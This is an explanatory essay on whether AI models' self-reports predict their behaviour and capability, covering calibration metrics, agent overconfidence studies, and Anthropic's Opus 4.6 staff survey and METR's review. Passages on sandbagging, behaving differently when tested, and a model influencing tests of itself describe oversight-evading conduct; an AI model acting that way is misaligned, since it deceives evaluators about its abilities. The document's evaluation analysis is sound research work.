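The evidence for such a bias is only suggestive. With 25 models, the confidence interval for the violation runs from −0.36 to 0.07, which includes zero. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but responsiveness was one of five traits and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons. If there were no real differences and the five comparisons were independent, at least one would reach the 5% level by chance 23% of the time. Several models also come from the same developers, so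 the sample contains less information than 25 unrelated models would.

Even so, the result should worry developers who check self-reports only against model judges, because they would have seen a correlation of 0.53 and might have concluded that the questionnaire works.

### Questionnaire answers and advice

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), the items and the behaviour match more closely. The researchers reworded 155 statements from psychological questionnaires as advice, such as recommending that an upset person try to see the other side. They used these to generate 2,262 *situational judgement tests*, short dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which supports the statement. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule.

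Twenty-five models rated their agreement with the statements and gave advice on the dilemmas. For each dilemma, they had to recommend exactly one action, which a model judge recorded. Ten people judged which action was better in each dilemma, so the researchers could restrict the comparison to dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. This restriction is useful because a model that usually recommends caution might reasonably make an exception when the right answer is obvious.

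All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the midpoint of an agreement scale does not correspond to 50% of a particular set of dilemmas. How often the impulsive action is chosen depends on how tempting the researchers made it, and people also chose it in about 42% of all their ratings.

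The rankings are better evidence because they don't require a common scale. Models that reported more of a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared statements within each model and found that, for several traits, the more strongly a model agreed with a statement, the less it supported that statement in the dilemmas.

The models may have differed little in the behaviour being predicted. On dilemmas that divided people evenly, ten models from different families still chose the same action at least 83% of the time on average. A narrow range lowers a correlation, as it does when two breathing meters are tested on similar patients. However, it cannot explain the mismatches between a single model's reports and its own behaviour.

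### Conditions under which self-reports predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, obtained a more positive result. They suspected that earlier researchers had asked about traits that were too broad. Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific action, while a stated intention to take that action correlates with taking it at about 0.47. They therefore adapted questions from the theory of planned behaviour, which ask about one action in one setting, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a card game.

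Eleven models answered these questions and then did one of four tasks in the same conversation. For each model and task there were about 54 runs with different settings and wordings, and the researchers correlated reports with behaviour across those runs. They then repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
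|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Resisting pressure to agree | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The first three tasks averaged 0.40 in the same conversation, similar to results for people. Standard personality questions about broad traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on those tasks under the same conditions.

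In the fourth task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative correlation based on research on people, and left this task out of the average of 0.40. Including it lowers the average to 0.25. A strong negative correlation could still be useful for prediction, but only to someone who knows in advance that the sign is reversed.

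Separating the conversations removed the correlation for pressure to agree. The models gave fairly similar self-reports in both versions of the experiment (0.59), but their behaviour in one did not predict their behaviour in the other (−0.02). The questionnaire apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues call this *context priming* and distinguish it from a common cause, such as training, that affects both the report and the behaviour. Only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive overall correlation with separate conversations.

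Giving each model a character to play made its self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but it did not restore a positive correlation in any model that had lost one.

### Why the studies differ

The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Contreras | Taubenfeld and colleagues | Kocielnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Broad habits of models | Statements matched to dilemmas | Intentions for one task |
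| Behaviour observed | Open-ended answers | Advice | Task results |
| Report visible during the task | No | No | Yes, then no |
| Main comparison | Between models | Between models | Between runs of one model |

Kocielnik and colleagues varied two of these features. Answers to specific questions matched behaviour much better than answers to broad ones, and for pressure to agree, the correlation disappeared without the shared conversation. But specific questions are not enough on their own, since Taubenfeld and colleagues derived every dilemma from a statement and still found a poor match.

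The comparison between runs tests whether a model's self-reports track changes in its own behaviour, not whether they show which of two models is more cautious. Suppose two models both report more caution, and act more cautiously, when an instruction mentions risk. Reports and behaviour will correlate within each model. But if the first model always describes itself as cautious and is the more reckless of the two, its self-reports will mislead anyone choosing between them. A correlation of 0.40 within models is therefore compatible with one near zero between models.

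### How to score a model's predictions about its own success

Models' reports about their capabilities are easier to check than reports about their dispositions because many tasks can be graded. The tester asks the model for the probability that it will solve each task, has it attempt the tasks, and compares the probabilities with the results.

*Calibration* is whether a model's stated probabilities of success match its actual success rate. A well-calibrated model solves 80% of the tasks it gives itself an 80% chance of solving. *Discrimination* is whether the model gives higher probabilities to the tasks it solves than to those it fails.

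The simplest calibration score is overconfidence, the average stated probability minus the share of tasks solved. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this score. *Expected calibration error* avoids that by grouping tasks with similar stated probabilities, taking the absolute gap between the average probability and the success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

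The usual discrimination score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 means the predictions separate solved from unsolved tasks no better than chance, and 1 means every solved task received a higher prediction than every unsolved one.

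The *Brier score* combines both properties:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the model solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks. Three sets of predictions would score as follows:

| Predictions | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
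| 50% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% for solved tasks, 70% for unsolved ones | 30 points | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 |

The model in the first row is 30 points overconfident, and its predictions do not distinguish one task from another. The second is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are equally useless for choosing tasks. The third ranks tasks best, despite having the worst calibration error. A company with past results could correct the third model's predictions by reading 90% as "will solve" and 70% as "will fail", but no correction could produce a ranking from the other two models' predictions. The second and third rows have the same Brier score, so it should not be the only score a tester reports.

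### Experiments on coding and agentic tasks

Early work used factual questions. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Researchers later tested this ability on programming tasks and on *agentic* tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

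They then gave models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing one if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and told the model the result of every contract it accepted. Even after repeated failures, every model's average prediction stayed above 50%. Some Claude Sonnet models nevertheless made much more money, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

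The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. This suggests that the stated probabilities were meaningful, since they predicted which contracts a model would accept. They were much less accurate at predicting which contracts it could complete. A self-report can therefore be a valid measure of what guides a model's choices even if it is a poor measure of the model's capability.

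In a third experiment, ten models worked on problems from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate after each action. Only four discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first step, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned about the problem. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

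*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The estimating copy saw either only the task and the existing code, or also the finished solution. In a third version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the solution before giving an estimate. Each cell gives overconfidence in percentage points, followed by AUROC:

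| Model and share solved | Before the attempt | After the attempt | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 35; 0.62 | 39; 0.58 | 26; 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 77; 0.53 | 55; 0.51 | 40; 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 37; 0.64 | 34; 0.55 | 20; 0.64 |

Seeing the solution did not help the models tell success from failure. If anything, they did so slightly better before the attempt, but the confidence intervals are wide. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the interval for the first AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the model more confident and leads it to give less weight to how hard the task is.

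Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad solutions. A simple statistical recalibration of the original estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad solutions than for good ones. If that result holds in a larger sample, the bug search makes their estimates better at distinguishing good solutions from bad ones.

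A model's average estimate of its chance of success can be accurate even when its estimates barely distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 37% at the halfway point and 17% after three quarters. Its actual success rate was 27%, so it went from overconfident to underconfident in the second half. Over the same period, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, which is barely better than chance.

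Predictions shared by all three models were usually wrong. Before the attempts, the models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

The hidden tests may exaggerate the overconfidence, because OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were broken so that every solution failed, and the models would otherwise have solved them as often as the rest. Their true success rates would then be about 50%, 31% and 39%, instead of 35%, 22% and 27%. They predicted 73%, 77% and 61% after the attempt, so they would still be overconfident by 22 to 46 percentage points. If the models had correctly solved every broken task, the gaps would shrink to between 4 and 25 points. Wrongly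 graded tasks would also make the models look worse than they are at telling the tasks they solve from the tasks they fail.

*Blind Spots* (2026) found similar results more recently when it asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell, which is the same compression seen in estimates of task times.

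*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that when an agent estimates its chance of success at every step, a score pooled over all steps mixes real foresight with the length and difficulty of the task. Suppose an agent solves 50 tasks in 10 steps each and fails 50 others after 40 steps each. It starts every task at 90% and lowers its estimate by one point per step, whatever happens. Scoring each step separately would expose the lack of foresight, with an AUROC of 0.5, because at any given step the agent gives the same estimate for tasks it will solve and tasks it will fail. Pooling all the steps would give an AUROC of about 0.88, because the lowest estimates come only from the long, failed attempts.

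### Screening confidence reports for validity

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when patients exaggerate their symptoms, hide them or give the same answer to everything. Standard questionnaires include *validity scales* that detect such patterns, which psychologists check before interpreting the rest. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) proposes doing the same with models' confidence reports.

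The proposal uses data from 20 models on 524 items. In most of the tests, a model answered a question, then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it was correct. From these choices, Cacioli calculated six indices:

| Index | Definition | Rejected if |
|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers the model keeps | 95% or more |
| K | Share of wrong answers it bets on | No fixed limit |
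| F | Share it withdraws of the answers that at least 85% of models keep | 50% or more |
| Fp | Share of correct answers it withdraws | 50% or more |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers it withdraws | Above zero |
| TRIN | Share of its more common choice, keep or withdraw | No fixed limit |

The screen rejected DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. The correlation between deciding to keep an answer and the answer being correct averaged 0.18 among the other 16 models and −0.20 among the four rejected ones.

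Part of this difference follows from the definitions, although Cacioli presents it as independent evidence for the screen. RBS is positive exactly when a model withdraws a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones, which makes the correlation between keeping and correctness negative. Three of the four models had a positive RBS, so their correlations had to be negative.

The average of −0.20 also depends on one model, DeepSeek-R1, whose correlation was −0.80. The other three models' correlations were between −0.03 and 0.05, so their reports contained almost no information. DeepSeek-R1's reports contained more than any other model's, and if it behaves the same way on new questions, a user could just reverse its decisions. The screen correctly rejects its reports as they stand, but calling such a strong signal "invalid" would be misleading.

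The screen can also pass useless reports. Cacioli simulated a model that keeps 80% of its answers at random, and the model passed the screen. Such a model falls well within the limits for L, F and Fp. Its expected RBS is zero, so its measured RBS falls above or below the limit by chance. Cacioli relies on the correlation between keeping and correctness to catch this case.

L, K, Fp and RBS require graded answers, and anyone who has those can calculate discrimination directly. F needs no grading, but it counts disagreement with other models as a fault, which is risky when models share errors. The screen is still useful as a warning against blanket confidence, because a model that keeps 99% of its answers gives users almost no help in deciding which ones to check, even if its accuracy is high.

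A model that passes in one format may fail in another. Twelve of the 20 models had inconsistent results between judging an answer they had already given and choosing in advance whether to attempt the question. Two models trained to reason at length also failed in opposite ways. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew most of its correct answers, while Qwen 80B Think kept nearly all of its wrong ones.

### Why a model's report and its test result may not be independent

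A model's self-report and its test result both come from the same system and training, so anything that affects the system can affect both. By contrast, when a company compares a staff poll with a benchmark, the errors mostly come from different sources.

Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 tasks in ordinary use but underperforms whenever a task looks like a test. When tested, it predicts a 40% success rate and solves 40 tasks. The tester will find no overconfidence, but both figures understate the model's capability by 30 percentage points. Contamination can cause the opposite error. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers may correctly predict its success on those tasks, but both the prediction and the result will be too high for new tasks of the same kind.

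Models can respond to signs of testing even when nobody intended them to. Contreras cites research by Salecha and colleagues in which models described themselves more favourably, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they answered more questionnaire items. The effect was larger in more capable models. If a model's behaviour changed similarly during a test, it would match the flattering description, at least until the test ended.

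A model might also deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Barkan and colleagues point out that this requires accurate self-knowledge. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 tasks, believes it has an 80% chance on each, and aims for 40 correct answers. It would make a real attempt at 50 tasks and solve only about 25 of them. That shortfall might be noticeable. Better calibration would remove it, so improving models' self-reports could also make sandbagging harder to detect.

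*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) notes that training a model to assess its own capability can change that capability, because the same model both assesses tasks and solves them. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each trained model's self-assessment with its capability after training, since a model that has correctly learned its former limits could be wrong about its present ones. Of the methods they compared, reinforcement learning best balanced accurate self-assessment with preserved problem-solving ability.

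These shared causes weaken agreement as evidence, but they do not weaken disagreement in the same way. When a model predicts a 73% success rate and the tests record 35%, at least one figure must be wrong as a measure of its success, even if the report and the performance are closely linked.

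## Designing a check on a capability estimate that rests on self-report

When a model's statements about itself are unreliable and its test scores have reached their ceiling, a developer can survey the people who work with it every day about its capabilities. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The survey results and an outside review of the survey are both public, and they show where a better check would have helped.

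### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 decision

Anthropic had to judge whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. If it could, the company's safety policy would require a written case that any risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals were acceptably low.

The tests of Opus 4.6 were no longer conclusive. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its testing, describes a task in which the model made a piece of code run 427 times as fast. The company had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a score below 0.6 on a set of small research projects would have ruled out entry-level ability, and the model scored 0.613.

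Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the five who answered "likely" or "already" had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and says that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported the result as none out of 16.

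Contacting only those who said yes can only lower the count. If two of the other 11 had also misread the question and would have said yes to the intended one, nobody would have found out. The sample was also so small that the 95% confidence interval for five yeses out of 16 (31%) runs from 11% to 59%. Even if nobody in the sample had said yes, up to 17% of all staff could disagree with the result.

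A larger survey would narrow these ranges, but it would not remove a bias that the respondents share. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in a company's survey of its own employees.

### Why METR rejected the argument but accepted the conclusion

In May 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rates each criticism by how much it matters:

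| Criticism | Rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50% | Significant |
| People judge AI's effect on their own work poorly | Significant |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
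| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk | Minor |

A "significant" issue casts real doubt on a claim without changing the main conclusion. METR rated none of the issues "critical".

The first criticism is the most damaging because a respondent who saw a 1% chance of replacement would have ticked the same box as one who saw a 49% chance. The 16 identical answers therefore could not establish that the chance was very low. The wording may also have influenced the answers. The opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling the capability level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

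METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up conversations, although it received only summaries of them. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the intended question, so an accurate count would be 15 noes and one missing answer. METR's rating of "minor" for the follow-up seems generous, since the follow-up reduced the number of yeses from five to zero.

Despite these problems, METR agreed that the risk was very low. METR writes that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in a dangerous field.

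A made-up example shows why the lack of reports matters. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model had this ability, and an 80% chance that the ability, if present, would have led to a public report by May. If false reports never occur, the lack of a report lowers the 10% to about 2%. But this evidence arrives only after release, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to release the model.

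METR's independence also had limits. METR discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although the company made no redactions.

### Later polls and system cards

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have considered possible biases in their estimates.

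The survey question asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they do only because AI makes it quick. But METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI, which would inflate their estimates. The median in the 16-person survey was a 100% gain, or 2x. The rise from 2x to 4x is weak evidence of faster progress because the model and the sample also changed.

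The poll also does not measure the ability to replace a researcher, because someone who produces four times as much may still choose every problem and correct every serious mistake.

Anthropic makes the same kind of claim about stronger models in newer system cards. The Mythos Preview card again includes internal survey results, along with examples of how the model falls short of the company's researchers. For Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the model remains well below its human engineers and reports that METR's testing was consistent with this. This improves on the Opus 4.6 case, where METR had to add the outside evidence in its review.

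Some system cards rely partly on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and not close to substituting for its researchers. Comparisons save work, but if the company has underestimated the stronger model, it may also underestimate the models it compares with that one.

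ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated and that the company now rates the risk as "low", with less conviction. The rating in February was "very low". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a trust that oversees Anthropic can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

### Define the target quantity and the threshold

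A better check starts with a claim that both measures can test. "Replace an entry-level researcher" is too vague, and Anthropic found that some respondents had judged an easier or different threshold. A company could instead ask whether the model can complete at least 80% of the tasks the company gave its entry-level researchers last quarter, including week-long ones, without help and to a standard their supervisors would accept.

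The 80% is a judgement, so the company should choose it before anyone sees a result. Because of METR's point about acceleration, the check also needs a second target quantity, such as how much faster a research team reaches a given result, and a single survey question can't cover both quantities.

The claim also needs to cover many cases that can be tested separately. One overall question about one model produces one verdict from the staff and one from the test, which is too little to estimate the error of either. If staff instead predict the model's chance of success on each of 40 tasks before the model attempts them, the company has 40 pairs of predictions and results. It can use these to calculate limits of agreement and to score the predictions for calibration and discrimination.

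### Choose a direct measure with other sources of error

The most direct way to measure this quantity is to have the model do the tasks. Supervisors can then grade its work mixed with that of entry-level researchers, without knowing which is which. The trial can still give a wrong result, for instance if the testers elicit too little of the model's ability, but such errors have little to do with what staff believe about the model.

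The company has to keep the direct measurement independent of the survey. If the people who answered the survey also grade the work, their opinions can affect both measures. The model can affect both measures too. Anthropic acknowledges that, under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own tests and analyse the results. The company did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but warns that a misaligned model could influence the measurement of its own capabilities.

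The trial should also include cases that would expose a biased grader. Anthropic did this when it compared models' research judgement with people's. A Claude judge looked at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was the better next step. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge that simply favoured models would have preferred them in both sets.

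### Match the version, the set-up and the period

Both measures should cover the same model under the same conditions. According to Anthropic, the 16 respondents based their answers partly on use of earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

The survey also asked about the next three months, while a test measures what the model can do now. The difference can be large. An experimental scaffold achieved the 427-fold speedup, more than twice the speedup from Anthropic's standard scaffold. The simplest solution is to ask staff about the exact set-up used in the test and estimate future improvement separately. For example, the company could measure how much improvements in scaffolding raised the previous model's success rate in the three months after its release.

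### Collect the reports first and word them neutrally

Staff should give their predictions before they see any test results, because otherwise the predictions may partly reflect those results. Each prediction should be a percentage. METR recommends either asking for percentages or adding an answer option such as "below 1%". It also asks companies to describe what access each respondent had to the model and for how long.

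An experiment can test whether the questions are worded neutrally, which is hard to judge by reading them. With 130 respondents, the company could ask half of them how likely the model is to succeed and the other half how likely it is to fail. If the wording has no effect, the shares who expect success should match. With 65 people in each half, the 95% margin of error for the difference is up to 17 percentage points. The experiment would therefore detect only a strong effect, and it would be nearly useless with 16 respondents.

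If the company still needs to clarify some answers, it should contact all respondents, or a random sample that includes people who said no, and publish the counts from before and after the clarification.

### Repeat both measures and add a third

Repeating the measurements shows how much random error each contains. The model can attempt each task several times, and several people can predict the result. If the predictions of any two staff members correlate at r across tasks, the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k people's predictions:

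R_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.2, one person's predictions are very noisy, but the average of 16 people's predictions has a reliability of 0.8. The formula does not account for errors that all 16 people share, such as general optimism about the model.

A third measure helps to locate the error when the first two disagree, as long as its errors have different causes from theirs. Tests by an outside organisation are a good choice. Anthropic's automation index would be weaker, because it draws partly on what staff write about their work. With three measures of the same tasks, the company can use the covariance formulas, or a latent class model if the results are yes or no.

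### Write down what each outcome will mean

The company should decide how it will interpret each combination of results before it has them:

| Staff reports | Direct test | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model has the capability, unless staff knew the scores or the tasks had leaked | Treat the threshold as crossed |
| Low | Low | The model lacks the capability in this set-up | Rule it out until the model or set-up changes |
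| High | Low | Staff overrate the model, or testers elicited too little | Retest with a set-up chosen by the most optimistic staff |
| Low | High | The test is too easy or has leaked, or staff have missed what the model can do | Retest on new and longer tasks |

Opus 4.6 was in the last row, with high test scores and mostly negative staff reports. Anthropic relied on the staff reports, which was reasonable because the tests mostly covered short tasks and respondents said the model struggled to manage week-long ones. But Anthropic had not set a cutoff for the survey in advance. It says only that it would expect a model above the threshold to receive "many" yeses across most or all fields, so nobody can say whether five out of 16 would have been enough.

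### Correct many reports with a few timings

Direct measurement is expensive, so a company will usually have many reports and few direct tests, but it can combine them. Suppose programmers report how much time AI saved on each of 400 tasks, and the reports average 50%. For another 40 tasks, drawn at random from the same pool, the company collects the same reports and also measures the saving by timing two similar programmers on each task, one with AI and one without. On these 40 tasks, the reports again average 50%, but the measured savings average 20%.

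The corrected estimate is the average of the 400 reports plus the average difference between timing and report on the 40 timed tasks:

50 + (20 − 50) = 20%

If the 400 reports had averaged 60% instead, the corrected estimate would be 30%.

Both groups of tasks contribute to the standard error. If the differences between timing and report have a standard deviation of 40 points, and the reports have one of 20, it is

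√(40²/40 + 20²/400) = √41 = 6.4 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 7% to 33%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 40 timed tasks, so collecting more reports would barely help:

| Tasks with reports only | Timed tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 6.4 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 160 | 3.3 |

The correction removes the average error of the reports, so their usefulness depends mainly on how much the error varies. If every report were exactly 30 points too high, the standard error would be only one point, and the reports would be very useful despite their large bias.

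This calculation is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines predictions about many items with measured outcomes for a few. The predictions usually come from a machine-learning model, but here they are people's reports. They need not be accurate, but the measured items must represent the rest, so the correction fails if programmers can choose which tasks to have timed, as they effectively could in METR's second experiment.

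Adding poor reports to the timings can make the estimate less precise than the timings alone. In the example, adding the reports improves precision only if the timed savings have a standard deviation above about 40.5 points. A more flexible version multiplies the reports by a weight estimated from the timed tasks. The weight falls towards zero when the reports don't track the timings.

#### When the timings may be biased

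The correction treats the timings as a reference standard, so any bias in them passes directly into the result. The programmers without AI might be out of practice at working that way, for example, which would make the saving look too large. If the company can limit the possible bias to 10 points, the range becomes:

| Possible bias in the timings | Range for the true saving |
|---|---|
| None | 7% to 33% |
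| Up to 10 points too low | 7% to 43% |
| Up to 10 points in either direction | −3% to 43% |

In the last case, the company could not even be sure that AI saves time. Timing more tasks would reduce only the random part of the error, so the range would still be 10% to 30% with unlimited timings.

These ranges allow for the worst possible bias. If the company thinks a small bias is more likely than a large one, it can treat the bias as another random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the range would be 4% to 36%. This range is narrower because it relies on an additional guess, which the data can't check.

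### Small samples of models and tasks

A company may need to test dozens of models to validate its staff's judgement once and rely on it afterwards. Suppose staff ratings and a direct test correlate at 0.3 across 25 models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.62, so the ratings could be useless or fairly good. An observed correlation of 0.3 is significantly different from zero only if the study covers at least 44 models. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study needs about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

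Tasks are easier to collect than models, but related tasks can provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, if 400 tasks come from 20 software projects, 20 from each, and the errors for tasks from the same project correlate at 0.1, the sample is only about as informative as 138 unrelated tasks. Results across one model's tasks also don't show whether staff can tell which of two models is more capable.

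Small samples limit what the direct test can show, especially when each task takes a week. If a model fails all of 10 such tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. It would have to fail 29 in a row for the company to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%.

### Which measure should prevail

If staff and the test still disagree after all this, the company has to act on one conclusion or the other. The right choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, given all the evidence. Let M be the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as capable has the lower expected cost if

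p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once p exceeds 4.8%. The answer "below 50%" in the Opus 4.6 survey could be enough to decide only if both mistakes were about equally bad.

To find p, the company needs to know how often each measure is wrong. Suppose it starts with p at 10%. The test says yes with probability 0.9 if the model has the capability and 0.3 if it doesn't. Staff say no with probability 0.4 if the model has the capability and 0.9 if it doesn't. If the test says yes, staff say no and their errors are independent, then

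p = (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 13%

This is well above 4.8%, so the company should accept the test result. But if staff would wrongly say no only 10% of the time, p would be 3.6% and the company should accept the staff's answer, so their record on earlier models is worth collecting. If a miss were only five times as bad as a false alarm, the limit would be 17%, and the company could accept the staff's answer in either case.

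A simpler rule is to accept whichever estimate is higher. It needs no error rates, which a company may not have, and it leaves little room to explain away an unwelcome result. It also makes technical sense when the higher estimate comes from a test, because a model that completes a new task under proper conditions can do that task, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic applies a version of this rule to its tests by counting the best score that any version of the model achieved during training.

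The main argument against the rule is that the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. With two unbiased measures that have equal, independent and normally distributed errors, the higher one overstates the truth by 0.56 standard deviations on average. With ten, the highest overstates it by 1.54. More measures also mean more false alarms. If each measure has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, at least one of five independent measures will raise one 41% of the time. A developer that tests more would then face more restrictions, which gives it a reason to test less. Frequent false alarms can also delay useful models and lead people to ignore warnings.

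The lower estimate is sometimes the more cautious one. If a company wants to use a model to find security flaws in its own code, the dangerous mistake is to overrate the model, so the lower estimate is the safer basis for deciding how many human reviewers to keep.

These arguments support different rules for different decisions. Accepting the higher estimate makes sense when the response is minor and reversible, such as running more tests or restricting access for a few weeks. When the response is major or hard to undo, the company should first estimate p. In either case, the company can publish both measures and its best estimate, so that caution in the decision doesn't distort the record of what the model can do.

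Anthropic partly separated the decision from the estimate with Opus 4.6. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the margin was unclear. It therefore prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.
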